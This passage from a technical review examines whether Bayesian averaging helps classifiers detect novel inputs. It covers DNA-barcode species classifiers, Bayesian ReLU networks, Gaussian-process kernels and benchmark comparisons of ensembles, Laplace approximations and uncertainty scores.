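With 19 sequences from four groups, α = 1 and σ = 0.25, the prior probability of a new group is 10%. With σ = 0, it would be 5%, as in a Dirichlet process. When σ is positive, this probability rises with the number of groups already observed. BayesANT estimates α and σ from the library, separately for each rank, and multiplies the resulting weight by the prior predictive probability of the DNA sequence.

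Zito and colleagues ran into the problem of vague priors when classifying DNA sequences. A uniform prior over sequences can make any particular sequence so improbable for a new species that the classifier finds too few new species. They therefore fitted the prior for a new species to the known members of its taxonomic branch. A new species in a known genus should have DNA much like that of the rest of the genus, which is a far more specific assumption than one could make about an arbitrary new image.

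One test of BayesANT used a Finnish library of 34,624 sequences from 10,985 species and held out a fifth of the sequences. In a random split, 884 of the held-out sequences came from species or higher groups absent from training. BayesANT correctly labeled 77.9% of them as new and placed 31.1% in exactly the right part of the taxonomic tree. It labeled 958 sequences as new in total, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 4.5%. In a harder split with 2,672 novel sequences, it correctly labeled 93.8% of them as new, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

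The extra class takes some probability away from the known species. The table compares BayesANT with a version of the same model that has no "new" option.

| Share of sequences with the correct species label | With "new" | Without "new" |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, known species | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Random split, all sequences | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| Harder split, known species | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Harder split, all sequences | 70.6% | 59.4% |

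Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common new species are, because a classifier without a new-species option mislabels every sequence from a new species.

The probabilities also needed a strong correction. Zito and colleagues used temperature scaling with a constant of 10, which turns odds of 10 billion to 1 into 10 to 1. A model simplified to make computation feasible, such as one that treats every position in the gene as independent, can be badly overconfident, and integrating out its parameters didn't fix that.

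Some new species cannot be detected from the barcode. When BayesANT wrongly assigned a sequence to a known species, the sequence matched that species at 98.3% of positions on average. Fujisawa and Imai (2026), in *Performance and Limitations of Out‐Of‐Distribution Detection for Insect DNA Barcoding*, tested detectors that use genetic distances or neural networks. Identification of known species remained accurate even with short, noisy fragments, but all the detectors became much less reliable at detecting unknown species when fragments were under 300 letters.

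A hierarchy also lets a classifier assign an input from an unseen class to a known group, which is more useful than only labelling it "new". *Classifying the unknown* (Badirli, Picard and colleagues, 2023) presents a hierarchical Bayesian model that assigns insects from undescribed species to a genus. The study used images and DNA from 1,040 species and left a quarter of the species out of training. The model identified the correct species for 96.7% of the insects from described species and the correct genus for 81.4% of those from left-out species. Genus accuracy for the left-out species was 73.4% with DNA alone and 35.9% with images alone. These comparisons show that including DNA improved accuracy, but they don't separate the effect of averaging over parameters from that of the hierarchy.

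### Naming several species, or none

A classifier can also reject all its known classes without describing a new one. Karlsson and Hössjer do this in *Identification of taxon through classification with partial reject options* for four species of warbler that even birdwatchers find hard to tell apart. Their Bayesian classifier uses three wing measurements and the bird's age, and returns a set containing one, several or none of the species.

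A species stays in the set if its class probability is at least a tenth of the highest. In simulations from the fitted model, always naming a single species was wrong for about 2.5% of birds. When sets were allowed, the answer left out the true species for 0.6% of birds, and about 8% of birds received more than one name.

Karlsson and Hössjer calculate a bird's typicality for each species, averaged over the parameters. They drop a species if its typicality times its class share is below 0.001, and they call the bird an outlier if no species is left. This happened to fewer than 0.1% of simulated birds from the four species, and Karlsson and Hössjer conclude that the rule guards against unknown species while rarely rejecting birds from known ones. The simulations measure only how often the rule rejects birds from known species, since they include no bird from a fifth species.

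Multiplying by the class share can prevent the classifier from ever naming a rare species. Karlsson and Hössjer gave the four species equal shares in these simulations, so the rule dropped a species only if its typicality was below 0.4%. But only 31 of their 54,155 birds were paddyfield warblers, a share of 0.06%. If they had taken the shares from the data, the product for paddyfield warblers would have been below the 0.001 cutoff for every bird, and the classifier could never have named that species.

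## Must a Bayesian neural network become less certain on unfamiliar inputs?

The detectors in the preceding sections all used a density or a distance for the input. A standard neural network classifier provides neither, because it models only the label given the input. Averaging over its parameters can make it less certain far from its training data, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this. The effect depends on the architecture and the prior, and in common networks it is often weak or absent.

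### What a network doesn't model

A neural network passes an input x through layers of simple units and ends with class probabilities P(y | x, w), where w stands for its parameters, or weights. Given training inputs x_i with labels y_i, the posterior is

p(w | data) ∝ p(w) · Π_i P(y_i | x_i, w)

The product measures how well the weights predict the training labels, but none of its factors measures how common the training inputs are. A network can therefore label every Adélie and chinstrap correctly without learning that bills only 15 mm deep are rare in both species.

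This rules out typicality and the "new species" option, which both need a density for the input. The remaining signals are class probabilities that don't strongly favor any class and disagreement among the predictions from different plausible weights. A designer can fit Gaussian classes to the network's features, as Lee and colleagues did, but then the detector depends on those Gaussians and not on averaging over the weights.

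The average itself has no exact formula for a network of ordinary size, so researchers approximate it in several ways:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weights from the posterior by simulating a particle that moves across it. It is accurate but slow. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, needed several hours on eight processors even for small networks.
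- The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and puts a Gaussian around its weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where small changes to the weights fit the data much worse.
- Variational inference chooses, from a simple family such as Gaussians, the distribution closest to the posterior.
- SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that an optimizer passes through during training.
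- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results of several passes.
- A deep ensemble averages several networks trained on the same data from different random starts. Many researchers treat its members as rough samples from the posterior.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that the Laplace and variational methods often describe the posterior around only one good setting of the weights. Very large networks need further shortcuts.

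### Why a plug-in network becomes certain

The case for averaging starts with the overconfidence of plug-in networks on inputs far from the training data. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and its log-odds are linear within each one. An input moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on the log-odds change at a constant rate, and the confidence approaches 100%.

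Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network becomes highly confident far from its training data in almost every direction, under a mild condition that a normally trained network is very unlikely to break. The pooled plug-in Gaussian classifier has the same flaw. Dividing the log-odds by a constant, as temperature scaling does, doesn't remove it in either classifier.

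Hein and colleagues also proved that a different architecture, the radial-basis network, avoids the problem without any averaging. Each unit responds to inputs near one stored point, and its response fades with distance. Far from all the stored points, every response is close to zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. A plug-in model can therefore give uncertain predictions far from the data if its units' responses fade with distance.

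The theorem by Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs. In practice, Hein and colleagues still found high confidence on unfamiliar images, and to reduce it they trained the network to give equal class probabilities on noise images.

### How averaging limits the confidence

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed a two-class ReLU network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights. The log-odds a at a given input are then approximately Gaussian too, with some mean m and variance v. The averaged probability of the first class is

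∫ σ(a) N(a; m, v) da, where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

This integral has no closed form, but a standard approximation takes three steps:

1. Replace σ(a) with Φ(√(π/8) · a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The factor √(π/8) gives the two curves the same slope at zero.
2. Average over a. Since Φ(√(π/8) · a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below √(π/8) · a, the exact average is Φ(√(π/8) · m / √(1 + πv/8)).
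3. Use the first step in reverse to return to σ.

The result is

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

In the outermost region, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. If the input moves outwards by a factor of r, their mean grows in proportion to r and their variance in proportion to r². The denominator depends on the square root of the variance, so it grows at the same rate as the numerator, and the ratio approaches a constant.

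Suppose m = r and v = 0.25r², so the standard deviation of the log-odds is always half their mean. As r grows, the ratio approaches 1/√(0.25π/8), or about 3.19, and the confidence approaches about 96%. A classifier that abstains below 90% confidence would still label every input beyond r = 3.

We can also calculate this limit without the approximation. Far from the data, each plausible setting of the weights gives a probability near 1 or 0, depending on whether its log-odds slope up or down. The average probability is then the share of settings with a positive slope. With a mean slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this share is Φ(2), or 97.7%. If four times as much data halved the standard deviation and left the mean unchanged, the share would rise to 99.997%.

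In the balanced, pooled case, the Student-t model averaged over how wide the classes might be, and its log-odds returned to zero far from the training data. The network instead averages over the slope of its log-odds. Nearly all plausible slopes may have the same sign however far away the input is, so the network's log-odds need not return to zero.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that it is enough to average over the weights of the last layer. The confidence then has an upper limit of

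σ(‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min / 8))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and λ_min is the variance of the weights in the direction that the posterior determines best. This guarantee can be very loose, since one well-determined direction is enough to push it close to 100%. The approximation never changes the label in a two-class problem, because the averaged log-odds have the same sign as m. A designer can therefore add it to a trained network without losing accuracy.

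### Tests on scaled noise

To test the theorem, Kristiadi and colleagues made images of random noise and multiplied every pixel value by 100. The results are not valid images, but they are far from the data. The plug-in version of a network that separated two CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 98.9% on the noise. Its AUROC was 11%, so it was usually more confident on the noise than on real photographs. A last-layer Laplace approximation lowered the average confidence to 50.6% and raised the AUROC to 99.5%.

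The theorem covers only two classes, and the results with more classes were less consistent. With ten CIFAR-10 classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method separated the noise perfectly. With the ten classes of handwritten digits it failed, with an average confidence of 99.9% and an AUROC of 9.6%. A Laplace approximation over all the layers reached an AUROC of 97.3% there. On house numbers, a more realistic unfamiliar input for a CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer method only raised the AUROC from 95.8% to 96.4%.

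The success on noise probably comes partly from how they set the prior, and not only from the training data. A wider prior lowers confidence everywhere, and they chose its variance to give both good predictions on familiar images and uncertain ones on unscaled noise. They explained that familiar data alone would be inadequate for this choice because such data provide little information about distant inputs.

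In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledged that the limiting confidence can still be too high. They traced this to the finite number of ReLU units. Beyond the last point where a unit switches on, the variance grows only as r². Their remedy adds infinitely many random ReLU units, spread evenly outwards from the origin. Each new unit adds variance beyond the point where it switches on, so the total variance grows as r³ and the confidence falls towards equal probabilities for all classes.

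The table continues the example above. The last column adds a small cubic term, 0.001r³, to the variance.

| r | Plug-in | Averaged | Averaged, with cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | ≈ 100% | 96% | 94% |
| 1,000 | ≈ 100% | 96% | 81% |
| 10,000 | ≈ 100% | 96% | 62% |

The extra units have almost no effect near the origin, where the method assumes the training data lie, so a designer can add them after training. For the same reason, the training data barely affect them. Their variance comes from the prior, which makes uncertainty grow with distance from the origin. An unfamiliar input close to the origin therefore gets almost no extra uncertainty.

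### Exact averaging in infinitely wide networks

D'Angelo and Henning studied Bayesian networks with infinitely wide layers, for which the average can be exact. When it is, approximation error cannot explain a network's failure to detect a novel input.

With suitable random weights, the output of a very wide network is a sum of many small independent contributions, so it is approximately Gaussian. In the limit, the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, which makes the network a Gaussian process. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, and the architecture determines the kernel. If the training targets are numbers with Gaussian noise, the posterior has an exact formula, so D'Angelo and Henning treated the two class labels as the numbers −1 and 1. The variance that remains at an input x after training is

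k(x, x) − Σ_i β_i(x) k(x, x_i)

where each β_i depends on x and on the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is what the training examples remove from it.

A radial-basis kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), has a prior variance of 1 everywhere, and the covariance between two outputs shrinks as their inputs get farther apart. Training examples therefore reduce the variance only at nearby inputs. With a single training example and a noise variance of 0.02, the remaining variance is 0.02 at the example, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. D'Angelo and Henning compare the sum subtracted from the prior variance to an estimate of the input density made by placing a small bump on each training example. Uncertainty under this kernel is roughly a constant minus that density, so it flags unfamiliar inputs even though the model was trained only to predict targets.

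The kernel of a ReLU network has neither property. For one hidden layer without bias terms (the constants that networks usually add to each weighted sum), it is proportional to

‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two inputs as seen from the origin. The prior variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin, and the covariance depends on angle and length instead of distance.

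Suppose there is one training example, at (1, 0), the kernel is scaled so that the prior variance there is 0.5, and the noise variance is still 0.02. The example removes 96% of the prior variance at (1, 0), and the same share at (10, 0), at (1,000, 0) and everywhere else on the ray from the origin through the example. The remaining variance grows with distance, but so does the predicted value, which stays about seven standard deviations from zero. The ratio of predicted value to standard deviation is therefore constant, as it was in Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem, where it limited the confidence.

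The variance can also be lowest where there are no data. At (−0.1, 0), on the other side of the origin, the training example does not reduce the variance, but the prior variance is only 0.005. The remaining variance at the training example is 0.019, almost four times as high. A detector based on this variance would flag the training example before the unfamiliar point.

Biases would change these numbers, but D'Angelo and Henning found no relation between the ReLU kernel and distance even in networks with biases. In one test, they drew 50 training inputs from two concentric rings, leaving no data in the centre or in the gap between the rings. Uncertainty in these two regions was too low to flag either one with the ReLU kernel, but high enough to flag both with the radial-basis kernel.

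They then checked finite networks with HMC. Even at moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the infinite network with the same type of unit. The ReLU problem also appeared when they treated the task as classification, with a network of only five hidden units. Changing the scale of the prior on the weights could drastically alter the uncertainty far from the data while the fit to the data stayed good. So the failures in these examples come from the model and the prior, and a better approximation wouldn't fix them.

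As in their counterexample with two candidate functions, the functions that remain plausible can agree in places where nobody has collected any data.

The radial-basis kernel was not a good detector for images. D'Angelo and Henning trained exact models on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as novel inputs. The AUROC was 99.5% with a ReLU kernel and 99.0% with the best radial-basis kernel. With other digits as novel inputs, the figures were 88.4% and 89.2%. Some novel images are closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some familiar test images are. No kernel width can separate these, because a kernel narrow enough to flag the novel images also flags the familiar ones.

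### When good predictions remove the warning

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalization and high uncertainty on novel inputs can conflict. They fitted noisy samples of a sine wave, once with a radial-basis kernel and once with a periodic kernel, which assumes a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had about half the error on held-out data, 0.014 against 0.029. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the training inputs, while the radial-basis kernel's uncertainty rose there.

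If the pattern does repeat, the low uncertainty is justified, because the model's predictions are correct even on inputs unlike its training data. Disagreement among plausible functions measures uncertainty about the answer, whereas a novelty detector is supposed to measure how unusual the input is. Paplhám and colleagues formalize this difference. The best possible score for novelty detection is the density of the novel inputs at x divided by the density of the familiar ones, which doesn't involve the labels.

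The distinction matters less for a gentoo, since a network trained on two other species cannot label it correctly. Even so, all plausible settings of the weights may predict "chinstrap", leaving no disagreement to detect.

### Directions the training data never used

Networks sampled from the posterior should disagree most when the data leave some weights completely undetermined. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of MNIST's handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image. The network multiplies these zeros by the weights attached to them, so those weights don't affect any training prediction, and their posterior is the same as their prior.

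If a test image has noise in its corners, the network multiplies the noise by random weights. Averaging over the weights doesn't cancel the result, because ReLU units set negative values to zero. If a unit's only input is a corner pixel with a value of 1, and the weight has a standard Gaussian distribution, the unit's average output is 0.40. In an ordinary trained network, the regularization that keeps weights small would have pushed this weight to zero, and the unit would ignore the pixel.

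The same thing happens whenever the training inputs don't vary in some direction, even if no single pixel is constant, as when two measurements always add up to the same total. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the posterior then equals the prior in that direction, and proved a similar result for the small patches that convolutional networks process.

A Bayesian network can lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a Bayesian network sampled with HMC was over five percentage points more accurate than a plug-in network of the same design. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the plug-in network.

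These are failures on familiar objects in corrupted images, so they don't directly measure novelty detection. Random weights in unused directions should make the sampled networks disagree about an image with bright corners, which could help flag it. But a slightly noisy "7" would trigger the same disagreement. A handwritten letter would not, because its corners are as black as any digit's. This disagreement depends on which directions an input uses, and unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data may use only familiar directions.

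Deep ensembles, dropout and SWAG largely avoid the loss of accuracy on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues explain that these methods stay close to ordinary training, which sets the weights that the training data don't determine near zero. An ensemble may therefore do well on corrupted images because it approximates the posterior poorly, so its success is weak evidence for exact Bayesian averaging.

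Izmailov and colleagues address this with a prior whose variance in each direction follows the variance of the training inputs, plus a small constant. This keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs barely vary. The prior made the Bayesian networks more accurate on most, but not all, of the corrupted images. It probably also reduces disagreement about novel inputs, because unusual values in those directions then have little effect on the networks' outputs.

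### What an exact posterior leaves out

Disagreement also fails when every plausible model makes the same mistake. Jiménez and colleagues divide a model's expected loss at an input into three parts:

expected loss = noise + bias + variance

The noise is aleatoric uncertainty. The variance measures how much trained models differ from one another, and the bias measures how far their average is from the truth. Both are part of epistemic uncertainty, but the spread of predictions contains no information about the bias, and computing the bias would require knowing the truth.

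Some bias arises because no setting of the weights matches the truth. Large networks are flexible enough to make this bias small, but they need regularization to learn from limited data, and regularization also biases their predictions. The prior in a Bayesian neural network has the same effect.

The model may even treat the bias as noise. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01, but all plausible models predict a mean that is off by 0.5. A model that also estimates the noise will then put its variance at about 0.26, the true 0.01 plus the squared error of 0.25. It will report high aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, when the aleatoric uncertainty should be low and the epistemic uncertainty high.

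Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation. The target curve oscillated rapidly with little noise on the left, and was simple but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble of ten networks missed the oscillations and overestimated the noise on the left. Its epistemic uncertainty was low in that region, where its predictions were most wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues also tested how much of the variance such methods capture. They generated 20 data sets from the same process and trained ten networks on each to measure how predictions varied with both the data and the random start. The ensemble captured only the variation from the random start, because its members were all trained on one data set. The other methods they tried, including several Bayesian approximations, also underestimated the full variance. They recommend treating all such estimates as lower bounds on the full variance.

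A Bayesian can object to this second test because a posterior describes what is plausible given the data actually collected, and isn't meant to describe how predictions would vary across other data sets. The two spreads nearly coincide in simple models with plenty of data, but they may differ in a neural network. The objection doesn't address the missing bias, which is the more serious problem for detecting novel inputs.

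*Can we trust our models?* (2026) is a direct reply. It accepts that the spread of predictions can't include the bias, and proves this for models that meet a calibration condition, but argues that such models can still be trusted locally. This gives limited reassurance about novel inputs, because checking calibration requires labelled examples, and none exist for a class that nobody has seen.

### Building distance into the network

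If the usual priors don't produce uncertainty in the right places, designers can try to specify it directly. For example, they can choose a prior over functions, such as a Gaussian process with a radial-basis kernel, and then look for a prior over weights that approximates it. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the known methods need a list or region of inputs where the approximation should hold. Elsewhere, the network's behaviour is again uncontrolled. Covering all novel inputs would mean describing them in advance, which is close to training on examples of them.

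Another approach changes the architecture. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, start from the question of what a classifier should output when it has no information about an input's label. If it has to minimize its loss in the worst case, the answer is equal probabilities for all the classes. The best prediction overall is then a mixture:

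P(familiar) · (the network's class probability) + P(unfamiliar) · 1/K

where K is the number of classes. For a bird that the network calls a chinstrap with 99% confidence, but which has only a 20% chance of coming from a familiar source, this gives 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 60%.

The formula needs the probability that the input is familiar, so it assumes a novelty detector already exists. It is also deliberately pessimistic. Liu and colleagues note that a classifier trained to recognise trucks can reasonably lean towards "truck" when given a pickup truck.

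They add the missing detector by replacing the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that has a distance-based kernel. Its uncertainty rises as an input's features get farther from those of the training examples. This isn't enough, because the earlier layers may give a novel input the same features as a familiar one, a problem known as feature collapse. For instance, training a network to separate Adélie penguins from chinstraps does little to make it preserve bill depth, and without that information a gentoo can look like a chinstrap.

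Liu and colleagues therefore add spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. In a residual network, where each block adds a correction to its own input, this also limits how much a block can shrink them. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most half the distance between those inputs, the block leaves them between 0.5 and 1.5 times as far apart as before. In a small two-dimensional example, the network gave low confidence away from the data only when it had both the new last layer and the normalization. The 2023 tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* describes DUE, another method that uses the same combination.

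The guarantee weakens with depth. After ten such blocks, the distance could be between a thousandth of the original and 58 times the original. Real networks may stay well inside those limits, but the limits no longer rule out something close to feature collapse.

Preserving distances between inputs helps only if those distances are meaningful. Liu and colleagues make this point with the example of sentences, where distance should reflect differences in meaning, not spelling. For photographs, D'Angelo and Henning's results show that pixel distance is a poor choice. If a network's features preserve meaningful distances, a plug-in Mahalanobis score can use them too, so a fair test of the Gaussian process layer would compare it with that score on the same features.

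## Do Bayesian networks detect novel inputs better than single networks in tests?

In most published tests, some Bayesian method detects novel inputs better than a single network, but the methods compared usually differ in more than averaging over parameters. A typical test compares several networks, scored by how much their predictions differ, with one network, scored by the uncertainty of its predicted label. The gain could then come from the averaging, the different score, or training more networks. A few recent tests on image classifiers make it possible to separate these causes, at least partly.

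### With a few hundred training images

Uncertainty about the parameters should matter most when training data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained small networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 of MNIST's handwritten digits. Their novel inputs were pictures of clothing, handwritten characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot), Japanese characters, and letters in various fonts. Each test compared an ordinary network with a Bayesian one of the same basic design. For the Bayesian network, they used a variational approximation with an independent Gaussian for each weight and averaged over 500 draws from it.

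They compared four scores in both versions:

- Entropy here means the entropy of the class probabilities.
- The largest logit is the highest of the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities.
- The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's logits to those of its fifth-nearest training image.
- The by-class score adds the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes.

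The Bayesian version of entropy uses the averaged probabilities, and the other three use averaged logits. A fifth score, mutual information, exists only for the Bayesian network. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −6, but the largest logit distinguishes the two cases.

The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the four novel collections.

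| Score | 500 images: single | 500: Bayesian | 1,000: single | 1,000: Bayesian | 5,000: single | 5,000: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 46.8 | 85.8 | 73.3 | 91.8 | 79.4 | 95.6 |
| Largest logit | 41.4 | 89.2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 76.1 | 96.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 86.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| By class | 84.9 | 90.4 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Mutual information | – | 86.7 | – | 90.4 | – | 95.3 |

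The Bayesian version does better in every pair but one. With entropy, the gain is 39 points for 500 images and 16 points for 5,000. But these gains are over a very low baseline. With 500 images, the single network's entropy did worse than guessing, and its AUROC on the Omniglot characters was only 14.5%, which means its predictions were usually more confident for a foreign character than for a digit.

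Using a different score removes most of this shortfall without any averaging. The single network's nearest-neighbour score reached 86.0% with 500 images, slightly above the Bayesian network's entropy. The single network's logits already contained the information that separates novel images from digits, but entropy didn't use it. Comparing the best score for each kind of network therefore seems fairer. On that comparison, the Bayesian network leads by 4.4 points with 500 images, 6.8 with 1,000 and 2.4 with 5,000.

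That lead can still matter in practice. Raina and Schmah report the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of novel ones. With 5,000 training images and the by-class score, the single network wrongly flags 23% of familiar images on average, and the Bayesian network flags 11%. With entropy, the averages are 65% and 17%.

Some of the remaining lead may come from the prior rather than the averaging. With 500 images, the Bayesian network was a much better classifier, labelling 92.6% of digits correctly compared with 84.2% for the ordinary network. Raina and Schmah had tuned the Bayesian network's prior. They had also reduced the prior's pull on the weights to a tenth of its normal strength, so the network didn't quite use the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes. The comparison lacks a single network that plugs in the most probable weights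 under the same prior.

Their test on CIFAR-10 comes closer to that control. Both networks were ResNet-18s, a standard design for images, and started from weights trained on ImageNet. The Bayesian network also used those weights as the centre of its prior. With 5,000 training images, averaging raised the AUROC from 90.5% to 91.2% for entropy and from 90.7% to 92.6% for the largest logit. The AUROC rose by 0.6 points for the by-class score and fell by 0.5 points for the nearest-neighbour score.

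With the same number of training images, the gain for entropy was 16 points on digits and less than one point on photographs. The images and networks also differed, so the comparison is not clean. But the results are consistent with the large gains coming mostly from prior information, which both networks had on CIFAR-10.

### Ten networks on ImageNet

Deep ensembles have mostly done best in tests with full-sized training sets. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) follows Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 protocol, which trains networks on CIFAR-10 and tests them on corrupted photographs and pictures of house numbers. A deep ensemble separated house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 92.4%, the best of the four methods compared. Monte Carlo dropout also improved on a single network.

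Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent comparison, a benchmark of 23 methods in the software package *probly*. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a larger related network, on ImageNet. They ran everything with three random seeds. The table gives the AUROC in percent for some of the methods.

| Method | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
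|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 78.8 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 74.8 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.3 | 78.0 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| Laplace approximation | 78.5 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 80.6 | 82.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
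| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 68.1 | 79.8 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| Evidential deep learning | 73.5 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior Network | 54.7 | 56.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The ensemble of ten networks beat the single network in all four columns, by 0.6 to 4.1 points. Its lead was under one point when the task was to reject images that the classifier would mislabel. The variational network, which averages over parameters most literally, did no better than the single network on far novelty for ImageNet and worse everywhere else. It uses the same kind of crude approximation that helped Raina and Schmah with a few hundred digits. With 45,000 or more training images, there is less parameter uncertainty to represent, but any harm from the approximation remains.

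The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble on ImageNet while starting from one trained network. That looks like a success for averaging over parameters, but on CIFAR-10 the same method fell slightly below the single network. Dropout doesn't behave consistently either, since it lost to the single network here on CIFAR-10 and beat one in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*

The temperature scaling result makes it harder to credit the gains to averaging. Temperature scaling divides one network's logits by a constant and averages nothing, yet on ImageNet it gained 1.1 points on near novelty, more than the ensemble did, and 2.4 on far novelty. This division can change how images rank by top probability when there are a thousand classes, though not when there are only two. Suppose one image has a single serious rival label, two logits below the top one, and another image has 999 rivals, each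 nine logits below. The top labels get probabilities of 88% and 89%. If we divide all the logits by two, the probabilities become 73% and 8%, and the second image now looks far more unusual than the first.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues also tested an ensemble of ten networks that share all their layers except the last. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was about 50% for both near and far novelty. Last layers trained on the same features apparently learn nearly the same thing, so their disagreement is almost no help in detecting novel inputs. Useful disagreement comes from networks that have learned different features, but these take longer to train. On CIFAR-10, training took about half an hour for a single network and five hours for an ensemble of ten separate networks.

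### The same networks, scored differently

The credal wrapper in the table uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. Only the score differs, so the difference between those two rows can't come from averaging or extra training.

The ensemble's score is mutual information. The credal wrapper instead takes the lowest and highest probabilities that the ten networks give each class. Its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all distributions within those limits (the "credal set").

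Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, describe a family of scores to which mutual information belongs. Each asks how much loss the averaged prediction would cost, on average, if one of the plausible predictions were the true one:

score = average over θ of [loss of the averaged prediction if θ is true − loss of θ's own prediction if θ is true]

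With logarithmic loss, this is mutual information. With Brier loss, it is the average squared distance of the networks' predictions from their mean. With zero-one loss, which counts only wrong labels, it is zero whenever all the networks choose the same label.

The table shows the scores for three patterns of disagreement among ten hypothetical networks that must label a bird as a chinstrap or an Adélie.

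| Probabilities for "chinstrap" | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one | Credal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90%, one at 60% | 0.04 bits | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 bits |
| Five at 90%, five at 60% | 0.09 bits | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 bits |
| Five at 90%, five at 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.53 bits |

The credal score depends only on the networks' most extreme predictions, so one network that disagrees with the rest affects it as much as five would. Mutual information gives a single outlier little weight. Many novel images may well produce predictions like those in the first row, where most networks are confidently wrong and one is uncertain, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

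On ImageNet, changing the score added 1.7 points for near novelty and 0.8 for far novelty. On CIFAR-10, it added 1.7 and 2.4 points, respectively. Two of these four gains were larger than the corresponding gains from using ten networks instead of one.

A bad score can lower the AUROC much more. When Hofman, Damke and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 ensemble fixed and replaced mutual information with the zero-one score, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 90.1% to 79.9%, well below the single network's 87.2%. All ten networks give the same label to most inputs, familiar or novel, and the zero-one score can't rank those inputs.

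Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier found the same order in separate tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. They tried dropout, a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation on three collections of novel images, and mutual information was best in all nine cases. It led the zero-one score by about 4 to 13 points but the Brier score by at most 1.3. They suggest that it does well because logarithmic loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. They also warn against treating it as the best score everywhere, since the result depends on which novel images a test includes.

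Mutual information detected novel inputs poorly in Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 test. Its average AUROC was 68.7%, compared with 91.2% for the entropy of the averaged prediction from the same draws. They attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior, because mutual information worked well on digits with a more flexible prior. But the two tests also differ in network, images and pretraining, so the prior may not be the whole explanation.

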